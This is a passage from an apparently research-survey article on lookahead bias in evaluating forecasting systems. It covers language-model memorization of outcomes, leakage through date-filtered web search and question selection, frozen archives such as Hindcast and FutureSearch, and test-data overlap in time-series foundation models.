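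DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 have significantly negative estimates. Unless memory made their forecasts worse, the control's score must have fallen faster than theirs for other reasons, and the same problem could hide an effect of memory in the other models. The choice of control also affects the estimates. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a deliberately poor match, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055 but was still not significant.

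Qwen3.5 also has a vague stated cutoff, "2026", so the dividing date of July 2025 probably falls within its training period. The model may therefore have memorized outcomes from both sides of that date. If memorization raised its scores equally on both sides, the estimate would be zero however large the inflation was.

### A jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5

ForecastBench's archive provides a better control, because forecasts that a model submitted before the results existed can't draw on memory of those results. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with archived forecasts by the related models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-Mini on the same questions. At GPT-5.5's stated cutoff in December 2025, its advantage over those models dropped by 0.078, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. By comparison, 64 exposures to planted documents had produced a gain of 0.063.

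The jump persisted in several checks. It was 0.087 with a window of 60 days on each side and 0.061 with 120 days. Archived forecasts for later questions tended to be made closer to the settlement date, which makes them more accurate, so Zhang and Stadie restricted the comparison to forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead. This raised the jump to 0.108, though they chose the restriction after noticing the imbalance. A steady drift between the models was too small to explain the jump.

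The estimate of the jump rests on only 60 questions that settled in the 90 days before the cutoff and 339 that settled after it. Jumps as large as 0.048 also appeared at dates without a cutoff, where there should be none. Moving the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier should have reduced the jump to 0.042, but it became −0.017, based on only 18 earlier questions. In Jia's recall test, GPT-5.5's memory of market movements ended in June 2025, six months before this jump. Its memory of political news may extend later, but the gap makes it less certain that memory stopped exactly in December.

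The table's estimate of 0.034 is for the same model and date. It is probably smaller because its control models had cutoffs a month later and may have memorized many of the same results, so subtracting their scores removed part of GPT-5.5's gain. Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a sign of contamination at the cutoff and don't accuse OpenAI of misconduct. OpenAI had good reason to train on news from 2025, and that would be enough to explain the result.

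### Programming problems as a positive control

A method that mostly finds no contamination should be able to detect it where there is already good evidence of it. Zhang and Stadie therefore tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming-contest problems dated by contest. Participants often post solutions online after a contest. They measured how often models solved a problem on the first attempt, and used models with 2025 cutoffs to adjust for changes in difficulty.

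GPT-4o's success rate dropped by an extra 9.0 percentage points at its training cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by an extra 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model showed a significant sudden change at any of the five other dates tested. GPT-4o's drop remained significant in a comparison of problems of similar difficulty, while Claude's became borderline significant.

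The method was less successful with models whose cutoffs fell later in 2024. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2 showed no significant jumps, and DeepSeek-V3 showed them only at dates other than its own cutoff. The estimate for GPT-5 was −11.9 points, because the control models improved more than GPT-5 did on problems from after September 2024. The method works on this benchmark when the models compared follow similar trends, but it can fail badly otherwise.

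### What a null leaves open

If scores don't jump significantly at the training cutoff, that limits how much memory can have helped just before it. But memory may be stronger for earlier periods, since models' recall of economic data often fades months before the stated cutoff. An evaluator who looks for a jump at the stated cutoff may therefore be comparing two periods that the model barely remembers, while most of the backtest comes from years that it remembers well.

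Difference in differences can cover those years only if the control was not exposed to any of the results and its scores would have changed in the same way as the model's without contamination. Even then, the evaluator should report the whole interval instead of calling the backtest clean. For Qwen3.5, the estimate of 0.020 is compatible with inflation of up to 0.074, even if the control was a good match.

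Both methods also need many questions with different settlement dates. ForecastBench has hundreds. But a monthly statistic such as US inflation has only about three new values in the 90 days on each side of a cutoff, which is too few to distinguish a jump from an ordinary surprise.

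## Past questions combined with a date-limited web search

A simple way to prevent a model from recalling answers in a backtest is to use only questions that resolved after its training ended. But most forecasting systems also search the web, because a model's training data don't cover the months since its cutoff. Even if the training data are uncontaminated, information from after the forecast date can get in through the choice of questions or the search results.

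Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built an early system of this kind, described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites and prediction markets, all published after their models' training cutoffs. For each question, a language model wrote search queries, and the system retrieved news articles published up to a chosen past date, summarised the most relevant ones and gave a probability. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd and 0.208 for the best model without search. They knew of no earlier automated system that had come so close to the crowd.

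### Questions that could have settled only one way

Paleka and colleagues show that a model can deduce an answer from the fact that a question is in the test, as long as it knows roughly when the evaluator chose the questions. For example, an evaluator in 2025 who collects settled questions might include one from 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The question settled as "no" when she died in 2022. It could not have settled as "yes" by 2025, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

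More often the deducible answer is "yes", because a question about whether something will happen by a distant deadline settles early only if it happens. Halawi and colleagues therefore used each question's official deadline to space the past dates for their simulated forecasts. Spacing them by the settlement date would have revealed which questions settled early.

They chose the questions less carefully. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had deducible answers, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In PROPHET, a question set from 2025, the share was at least 10%.

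This probably had little effect on the 2024 result. If the system would otherwise have scored 0.25 on those 3.8% of questions, and deduction gave it a perfect score on them, its average improved by about 0.01, a third of the gap between its score and the crowd's. Paleka and colleagues claim only that the system could have made such deductions, not that it did.

The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Questions about scheduled economic statistics meet this condition because the release settles them on the same day whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

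### Questions written from news reports

Some evaluators have a language model write questions from news articles after the events, so they can have as many questions as they want. But news articles mostly cover things that happened. One question in Daily Oracle, a benchmark built this way, is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so a forecaster who knows that the question was written from a news article should answer "yes".

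Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They also trained a small language model from 2021 to answer the benchmark's yes-or-no questions from their wording alone. It got over 80% right on later questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of model got only 55% right on Metaculus questions, which people had written before the events.

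A backtest built from news articles also misses questions about subjects that have dropped out of the news. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters soon stop writing about it, so the backtest is unlikely to include a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could have faced that question, and the correct answer would have been zero. Leaving out such questions makes company forecasting look easier than it is.

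Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid most of this by starting from calendars published before the as-of date. For example, a question with an as-of date of 1 July 2026 asks whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. A fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier values, so the result can't influence it. They concede that some of the other questions in their first release were written with the outcomes visible.

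### Google and DuckDuckGo with a date limit

Even when the questions are well chosen, the model needs to read about them, usually through a search engine with a date limit. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the date limit works on 393 settled questions from Metaculus tournaments.

For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries. The researchers ran them on Google and DuckDuckGo, with results limited to dates before the question opened, and downloaded about 100 pages per question. A second language model, which was given the answer, rated each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (the page reveals the answer), with 3 meaning that the page contains a major clue.

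| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Leakage was more common with older as-of dates. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained information from after the as-of date, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change.

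The figures for whole questions may be somewhat too high. A question counts as leaky if one of its roughly 100 pages gets a high rating, so even rare false alarms can raise the figures. When people checked 134 of the ratings, they agreed with 18 of the model's 23 ratings of 4 and lowered the other five to 3. The model could also miss leaks, since it was given only selected passages of long pages.

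To see how much the leaks could help, El Lahib and colleagues gave different groups of pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it for forecasts. They used 93 questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages rated 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
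| Only pages rated 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Five leaky pages more than halved the Brier score, while more than 70 clean pages hardly changed it. But El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 questions because at least one page revealed the answer, so the average improvement across all questions would be smaller. A real system would also get the leaky pages mixed in with clean ones and might overlook them. The experiment therefore shows how much leaks can improve a score, but it doesn't measure how much they inflated any published score, including that of Halawi and colleagues, who used news services that this study did not test.

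### How later information gets past the date limit

Most obviously, a date-limited search can return later information when someone has updated an old page. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile-launch database that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.

Financial pages are often designed to update, so a date-limited search can return one that shows later data. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, give the example of Yahoo Finance's page of historical Apple share prices. Its address is old, so it passes the date limit, but its table runs up to the day someone opens it. Companies can also revise past accounts. Enron restated its 1998 to 2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues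 note that many databases no longer give the original figures.

A page can reveal later information even if the article on it hasn't changed. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but a panel of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

The date on a page can be wrong, so checking it doesn't solve the problem. One page that El Lahib and colleagues retrieved was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

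Sometimes a page leaks an answer by not mentioning an event. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a model could reasonably conclude that none had occurred.

The order of the search results can also leak information, even if every page was published before the date limit. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A search for "Yamal", limited to the first half of 2022, returned a fan forum's discussion of a 14-year-old footballer, Lamine Yamal, among the top five results. Today's Google ranks these pages highly because of what happened later, so a forecaster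 who sees them learns which old facts turned out to matter. These few hand-picked searches don't show how often this happens or how much it improves forecasts.

### Checking every page before the model sees it

One response is to keep the live web but have a second language model filter the search results. Chai and colleagues tried this on 61 past questions from FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 64 out of 100 with unrestricted web access and 33 with the filter. Four other models lost 25 to 37 points.

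This comparison doesn't show how much information would leak through a date limit alone, because the unfiltered models had no date limit. Some of the drop may also come from the filter removing legitimate pages. The filter is given the answer and blocks anything that strongly implies it, which can include a good forecast from before the event. Wang and colleagues point out that it blocked an award-nomination forecast published two days before the announcement.

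Filters can also make forecasting too easy. Suppose an article predicted the wrong result and its publisher later added the real one. The original version could have misled a forecaster at the time, but the filter removes the whole article. Paleka and colleagues warn that this makes a model look better than it is.

Wang and colleagues use a reviewer that sees neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether a page's text was public before the as-of date. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When they had it review 3,087 pages again with more effort, it found 14 that it had let through the first time even though they contained information from after the as-of date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that about 1.5% of search results still leaked after four layers of protection. If those leaks were spread at random, a model that saw 50 results would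 have a 53% chance of seeing at least one.

### Hindcast's archive of Reddit posts

A frozen archive avoids updated pages because the evaluator stores the text once and never changes it. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built one from monthly snapshots of the discussion site Reddit. It contains 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums, dated January 2024 to January 2026.

Every item has an exact creation time, and the database returns only items created before the as-of date. This applies whether the model searches by topic, opens a discussion or looks up an author's earlier posts. Later edits or deletions on Reddit don't change the stored copy. A small leak of later information may remain, because the archive leaves out posts with few votes or comments. Some votes and comments may have arrived after the as-of date, so the archive could favour posts that later events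 made popular.

Ye and colleagues tested nine open models on 216 Polymarket questions, with and without access to the archive. The as-of date was the day before each market closed, or the archive's last day if that was earlier. The table gives the models' Brier scores.

| Model | Without the archive | With the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
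| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 |

The archive improved the scores of eight of the nine models, although without it five of the nine did worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%, which gives a score of 0.25. It helped most on sports and awards questions. It worsened scores on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, so models without the archive were usually right to answer "no". With the archive, models wrongly treated fans' excitement as evidence that a song would reach the top.

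### Questions chosen because Reddit was right

Hindcast has a different problem, which is that its questions were selected using their outcomes. Ye and colleagues began with 3,427 markets that had settled as "yes" or "no". They used a language model to rate how strongly the Reddit posts from before each market closed supported the actual outcome. They kept only the markets with strong support and drew 106 questions that settled as "yes" and 110 that settled as "no".

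The test was meant to leave out events that Reddit users had barely discussed, since an archive can't help with those, but it also removes events that they discussed at length and got wrong. Suppose Reddit discussions point clearly to one result on each of 100 questions, and that result is correct for 60 of them. If an evaluator keeps only those 60, a forecaster who always goes with the result favored on Reddit gets a perfect score.

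The models' modest scores show that the real selection was less extreme, but it skews the results in the same direction. Wang and colleagues make the same objection, noting that the set favours questions that can already be answered from the archive. The improvement in the table therefore probably overstates how much Reddit would help with new questions. An evaluator could instead select questions by how much people discussed them, using a judge with no information about the result.

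The archive also doesn't stop a model from using what it remembers from training, so Hindcast relies on its nine models being older than the events in its questions. Testing a newer model requires newer questions, and the archive will contain less and less of the news relevant to them unless the researchers extend it beyond January 2026.

Evaluators also have to stop models from getting information from outside the archive. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays events from a store of 7.36 million news articles, lets models run programs, so it blocks web search and commands that could download pages. Models can open only articles published up to the simulated date.

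### FutureSearch's stored web pages

Reddit has little material on some subjects, including many companies. The forecasting company FutureSearch stores a much wider range of sources. According to FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, the company's software collects 10,000 to 20,000 web pages about each question when the question is asked, including news, government filings and analysts' reports. Models tested later can search only this collection.

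*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz et al., 2026) used this method on 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved that December. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.131, of the four leading models compared. The newer Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October in its forecasts, even though its search was limited to the stored pages.

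FutureSearch's search isn't fully frozen either. It runs each query through today's Google, removes pages it hasn't stored, and writes new excerpts from the stored versions of the rest. This prevents leaks from updated pages but keeps Google's current ranking, so the "wuhan" problem remains. Wang and colleagues rank the documents in their own archive by matching words, using only word counts from before the as-of date. Paleka and colleagues had suggested a simple system like this but warned that it may find pages that are much less relevant.

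Across the eight models in Wang and colleagues' test, a frozen archive of news articles and old versions of Wikipedia pages gave about four fifths of the improvement that came from searching both the archive and the screened web. GPT-6 Astra's results correspond to a Brier score of 0.209 without search, 0.180 with the archive alone and 0.173 with both. For finance and economics questions, adding the web made little difference, probably because newspapers cover scheduled statistics and company results closely.

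An incomplete archive can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 made eight attempts at each of 200 questions that Liptay and colleagues had picked as difficult. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the archive lacked a crucial page, the model had reasoned badly, or the outcome was a genuine surprise.

FutureSearch's latest set has 2,386 questions with as-of dates in late April and May 2026. The best single model on it, Claude Opus 5, has a training cutoff of May 2026, so FutureSearch checked whether it had memorised outcomes. The model failed all five recall queries about events that May, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby. Its lead over other models was no larger on questions close to its cutoff, and a sample of its search queries contained no terms that became relevant only later. Five failed recall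 queries are weak evidence against memorisation, but the lack of a larger lead near the cutoff is stronger evidence. FutureSearch acknowledges that fresher background knowledge may still have helped the model decide what to search for.

A backtest that relies on stored web pages can't cover the years before anyone began storing them, and the models' training cutoffs limit it further. FutureSearch forecasts companies' revenues and profit margins up to 2035, but its backtests cover only a few months. FutureSearch therefore warns that the backtests' accuracy scores don't carry over directly to those forecasts.

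## Time-series models tested on series they were trained on

Some forecasting programs read no web pages but may still have been trained on the values they are asked to predict. A time series is a list of values in time order, such as monthly unemployment. A time-series foundation model, such as Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM or Salesforce's Moirai, is trained on a huge collection of time series and can then predict the next values of a new one without further training.

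Economists usually fit older statistical methods to one series at a time, so a fair test only has to hide the end of that series. This isn't enough for a foundation model, because its developers collect training data from the same public archives that evaluators use.

### GIFT-Eval and the effect of a leak

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark on which developers now rank time-series models. It has 23 datasets with about 144,000 series on subjects such as traffic, energy and sales, and it tests models on the last 10% of each dataset. Nearly 100,000 of the series are economic or financial, which matches the number of series in M4, a public collection from a 2018 forecasting competition. The benchmark also comes with a separate training collection that excludes the test data, but developers don't have to use it.

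Aksu and colleagues tested the effect of a leak by comparing two versions of Moirai, one of which was trained on a collection that overlaps with the test data. The table shows the results for the largest model size. Each score is the error of the whole forecast distribution relative to that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. Lower is better, and a score of 1 matches the naive forecast.

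| Test data | Forecast length | Without the overlap | With the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, every five minutes | Short | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Seattle traffic, every five minutes | Medium | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Seattle traffic, every five minutes | Long | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Seattle traffic, daily | Short | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Restaurant visits, daily | Short | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The overlap halved the error in one task and made little difference in others. On another daily traffic dataset, the medium-sized model had a higher error with the overlap (0.35) than without it (0.27). An evaluator therefore can't correct a contaminated score by adjusting it by a standard amount.

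The leaderboard marks leaks in a column called "TestData Leakage", which the organisers added in August 2025 after several groups asked for fairer comparisons. According to Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL* documentation, developers fill it in themselves with "Yes" or "No". A model trained only on the earlier part of a test dataset counts as "No", but it can't be labelled "zero-shot", a stricter category the organisers introduced later that month. *TS-Arena* (2025) objects that the flag doesn't make the models comparable. The flag shows that a score may be too good, but not by how much.

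### Which models trained on which tests

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was also used to test Chronos and TimesFM on supposedly unseen data. Each use may be legitimate, but the dataset can't provide a fair comparison of all four models.

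Overlaps are hard to find because people rename and transform datasets. One archive contains both the Australian data and a copy of part of it under another name, with every value divided by 1,000. Chronos was trained on solar power data from all US states at intervals of five minutes and one hour, and GIFT-Eval includes the Alabama data at intervals from ten minutes to a week. Meyer and colleagues also found that the original TimesFM seems to have been trained on an hourly traffic dataset that appears in its own paper's test results.

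Li, Xie and colleagues (2026, *TSFMAudit*) checked the documentation of six models for training on M4. They found that Chronos, TiRex, Moirai 1 and TimesFM 2.0 had trained on M4 data, and found no record of this for Moirai 2 or Kairos. The documentation doesn't always show whether the training data included the final values of each series, which GIFT-Eval uses for testing. M4 supplies most of GIFT-Eval's series but only 6 of its 97 tasks, so a leak there would have a limited effect on a model's overall rank.

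Another benchmark, *fev-bench* (2025), asks developers to report overlaps for each of its 100 tasks.

| Model | Tasks with a reported overlap |
|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 28% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 10% |
| FlowState | 8% |
| Toto-1.0 | 8% |
| TiRex | 1% |
| Chronos-2 | 0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0% |

The organisers replace a model's scores on the overlapping tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model. Developers therefore gain nothing from training on a test and lose little by admitting an overlap. But the method relies on developers to know and report what they trained on.

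### Different series moved by the same events

A model can also benefit from later information without having seen the test series, which Meyer and colleagues call indirect leakage. This is the numerical version of outcome contamination, because one event affects both the training data and the result.

Suppose a model was trained on country A's industrial output up to the end of 2020, but never on country B's. An evaluator gives it B's output up to February 2020 and asks for the next four months. Suppose also that output in February 2020 is 100 in both countries.

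| Month in 2020 | Country A | Country B | Forecast for B without data from 2020 | Forecast for B that copies A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90 | 86 | 100 | 90 |
| April | 70 | 68 | 100 | 70 |
| May | 78 | 80 | 100 | 78 |
| June | 88 | 90 | 100 | 88 |

The leak reduces the average error from 19 points to 2.5. The second forecast is more accurate only because the model has learned what the pandemic did to factories. To apply this to B, the model has to match the current point in B's series to the same moment in A's. Many of these models get no dates or names, so they would have to do this from the numbers, for instance because both countries had the same slowdown in 2019.

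Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid in 2024. A model trained on bus, train and road traffic was used to forecast metro ridership. When all the training data ended before the metro test began, the average error was 439. When the other series continued through the test period, the error was 248, or 43% lower.

In the Madrid experiment, nearly all the training data were closely related to the test data, so Meyer and colleagues also tried an experiment where only a small part was. They trained two versions of a small model from scratch on 484 series, only seven of which were share indices, including Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei. The index data ended in December 2019 for one version and December 2020 for the other. Both versions then forecast the US S&P 500 during 2020, an index that was in neither training set.

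Up to 1 May, the version trained with data from 2020 had an average error of about 190 points, compared with 217 for the other. For the rest of the test, their average errors were practically equal (108.3 and 108.7). The leaked values made up less than 1% of the training data.

The evidence is weaker than Meyer and colleagues suggest when they call these results unambiguous. The version with the leak did better in eight of ten training runs, which would happen about 5% of the time if each run were a coin toss. The experiment also covers only one crash and one test series. One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, whose large American companies are mostly in the S&P 500 too, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model can learn from foreign markets alone.

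### Why every series needs the same cut-off date

Keeping whole series out of the training data doesn't prevent this leak. The model did too well on country B even though it hadn't trained on that country's series. Splitting each series at its own date doesn't prevent it either. GIFT-Eval reserves the last 10% of each dataset for testing, but its datasets end at different times, so the training part of one can cover the test months of another.

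Meyer and colleagues propose testing all compared models only on values from after the latest date in any of their training data. For example, if one model's training data end in June 2025 and another's in December 2025, the test for both has to start in January 2026. The start date moves forward whenever a model with more recent training data joins the comparison.

They would also apply the rule across frequencies, because training on daily electricity use for 2025 gives a model a lot of information about that year's monthly totals. *fev-bench*, by contrast, doesn't count the same dataset at a different frequency as an overlap.

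The statistician Rob Hyndman, in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, advises companies to test models on their own data rather than rely on public leaderboards. Private data solve the problem of reused datasets, but a retailer that tests a model on its own sales for 2020 still needs the date rule, because the pandemic that emptied its shops also affected thousands of public series that the model may have been trained on.

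The rule leaves very few GDP figures to test on. Adding more countries helps less than their number suggests, because GDP figures for the same quarter are correlated across countries, which is also the cause of the leak. Thirty countries' figures for one quarter therefore provide far fewer than thirty independent tests.

### TIME: fifty datasets that benchmarks hadn't used

In February 2026, Qiao, Pan and colleagues published TIME, a benchmark built from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. The datasets came from government websites, companies, universities, open repositories and forecasting competitions. A program flagged series that were faulty, nearly constant or pure noise, and people decided which to keep. The benchmark has 98 tasks, with forecast lengths chosen to suit each dataset's practical use.

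TIME uses new datasets, which makes it less likely that a model has trained on the test itself, but Qiao and colleagues go too far in describing it as free from data leakage. It tests models on the last part of each series, and these test periods don't all begin after a common date. A dataset that is new to benchmarks can therefore still cover the same months as related series in a model's training data. *fev-bench* adds that nothing stops developers from training future models on TIME, so in the long run it too depends on honest reporting.

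### TSFMAudit: does the model learn the data suspiciously fast?

An evaluator who doubts the developers' reports could try to detect exposure from the model's behaviour. Membership inference on text looks for data that the model predicts unusually well. This method works badly on time series, because a model can easily predict a smooth seasonal series it has never seen.

Li and colleagues therefore look at what happens when a model trains a little more. They expect a model that has already learned a dataset to improve on it quickly, with only small changes to its parameters. Their method, TSFMAudit, which they published in May 2026, works as follows:

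1. Take up to 50 series from the dataset and cut them into pieces, each with 128 past values and the 24 values to forecast.
2. Train the model on these pieces for ten rounds. After each round, record the forecasting error and how far the parameters have moved from where they started.
3. Divide the relative fall in the error by the distance the parameters moved. Li and colleagues call this adaptation efficiency.
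4. Repeat this with four reference forecasters that have never trained on other time series. Two are small untrained networks, one combines standard statistical methods, and one learned from photographs.
5. Compare the model with the references, using differences and ratios, and let a simple statistical classifier turn the comparison into a risk score.
6. Flag the dataset if its score is higher than that of every dataset in a calibration set that the model is believed not to have seen.

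Suppose further training reduces a model's error from 1.0 to 0.6 while its parameters move a distance of 2. Its efficiency is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. If a reference model improves by the same amount but its parameters move a distance of 8, its efficiency is 0.05. The comparison is needed because an easy dataset should raise the efficiency of every model, while earlier exposure to the data should raise only that of the model being tested.

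They tested the method on six models and 187 datasets, 137 from GIFT-Eval and its training collection and 50 from TIME. On the 137, the correlation between the method's verdicts and the documented exposure was 0.125, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is weak, though higher than the correlation for the model's initial error alone (0.044) or a numerical version of Min-K% (at most 0.015). The method's accuracy, averaged between exposed and clean datasets, was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

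Some of the weakness may come from wrong labels. Li and colleagues count a dataset as exposed only if official documents name it, so models may have been trained on some of the datasets labeled clean. Some datasets labeled exposed may also be clean. For example, they label TiRex as exposed to daily solar data, but Meyer and colleagues report that TiRex's developers had noticed the overlap and removed that dataset as a precaution.

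Li and colleagues applied the method to TIME, and it judged 292 of the 300 combinations of model and dataset clean. They take this as support for the claim that TIME is new. The two papers share a corresponding author. But the method also judges most exposed datasets clean. If it wrongly flags about 3% of clean datasets, as it did on TIME, an average of 60% implies that it catches only about a quarter of the exposed ones. A flag from TSFMAudit is a reason to investigate, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the dataset.

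### A test on data from 2026

Evaluators don't need to detect exposure if the test values are newer than the models. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, September 2026) reports such a test. It compares six pretrained models with four classical methods and three methods trained on each dataset, using forecasts that start on 1 January 2026.

The table gives the lowest average error in two of these groups. Errors are relative to the error of a seasonal naive forecast on the earlier part of the series.

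| Data | Best classical method | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.895 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.390 |

The pretrained models won on five of the seven datasets. On electricity, a simple statistical method called Theta ranked first, though its lead over the best pretrained models wasn't statistically significant. On exchange rates, the only economic data in the test, the thirteen methods, including the seasonal naive forecast, were indistinguishable. Economists would expect this, since they have long found exchange rates very hard to forecast. But with only 29 series and one starting date, the test could have missed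 a small advantage.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six models came out before the test period, but this is wrong for TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, according to Jain and Sen's *TimesFM-3* (2026). Its Wikipedia training data ends in November 2023, according to Google Research's documentation, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, so its Wikipedia results are probably clean, though its release date doesn't guarantee this. The conclusions don't depend on TimesFM-3, because the older TimesFM-2.5 did nearly as well on Wikipedia, and the best pretrained results on the other four datasets came from Chronos-2, which Amazon released in October 2025.

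The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, which also make up most of TimesFM's training data. To check whether this was a coincidence, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on every series. On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia but only 0.09 places ahead elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that using a later test period ensures that a model hasn't memorized the test values, but not that it is unfamiliar with that kind of data. They describe the effect as modest and acknowledge that TimesFM may be better at Wikipedia traffic for other reasons.

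A model that has learned from old page views how interest in a celebrity rises and fades can legitimately use that knowledge to forecast new page views, so such familiarity isn't lookahead bias. Its score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence of how well the model will forecast a different kind of series, such as company revenues.

### How much of the scores is leakage?

Nobody knows how much leakage has raised the scores of the released models. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have shown large effects of reused test data only in isolated cases, and that the size of indirect leakage in real models is largely unknown. To measure these effects, researchers would need pairs of full-size models that differ only in whether their training data include the test series, or related series from the same months. The Moirai comparison comes closest to this for reused test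 data, while the share-index experiment used only a small model.

The pretrained models still won most of the comparisons on data from 2026. Leaked test values can't explain those wins, so at least part of the models' advantage on older benchmarks is probably real.

The *fev-bench* ranking stayed the same when the organisers dropped the ten tasks on which at least one model had a reported overlap with its training data. But they left Moirai-2.0, the model with the most overlaps, out of this check. The original ranking had already replaced the affected scores with Chronos-Bolt's, so the check compares two ways of removing leaks and doesn't show what the ranking would be with the leaks left in.

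*Recall Residualisation* also tested time-series models, which were given no dates or names, on the months that language models had recalled. The time-series models did about as well as a simple rule based on the previous value, which suggests that recall depends on labels such as "S&P 500, March 2020". The result doesn't rule out leaks in longer or more distinctive series, such as the Seattle traffic data.

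*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) compared forecasting errors before and after June 2024. The errors of two time-series models changed by less than 2%, while those of the language model Gemini-2.0-Flash rose by about 15%. The time-series models' documented training data excluded the test series from both periods, so their steady errors suggest that the later period was no harder. This makes memory or recency a more likely explanation for Gemini's decline. The comparison doesn't show how a time-series model would have performed if it had trained on the test series.

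Some newer benchmarks collect forecasts before the values exist. TS-Arena does this, and so does Impermanent, which collects forecasts of activity on the programming site GitHub (*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, 2026). *fev-bench* accepts that this prevents leakage but argues that developers can't wait months to find out whether a change to their model helped, so it recommends using both this kind of test and tests on existing data.

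## Language models trained only on text up to a chosen year

The safe rule for time-series models is to test them on data newer than any of the models. An evaluator can follow this rule with language models without waiting for new data, by training a dated model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date. If the text ends in December 2019, the model can't have memorized what happened in 2020, so the evaluator doesn't have to hide names or estimate how much the model recalls. A dated model has the parameters θₜ, which nobody has for the large commercial systems.

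A model trained only on text up to a chosen year also goes out of date, so researchers build a series with a new model for each year. An evaluator then uses the 2014 model for forecasts about 2015, the 2015 model for forecasts about 2016, and so on.

### How researchers build a yearly series

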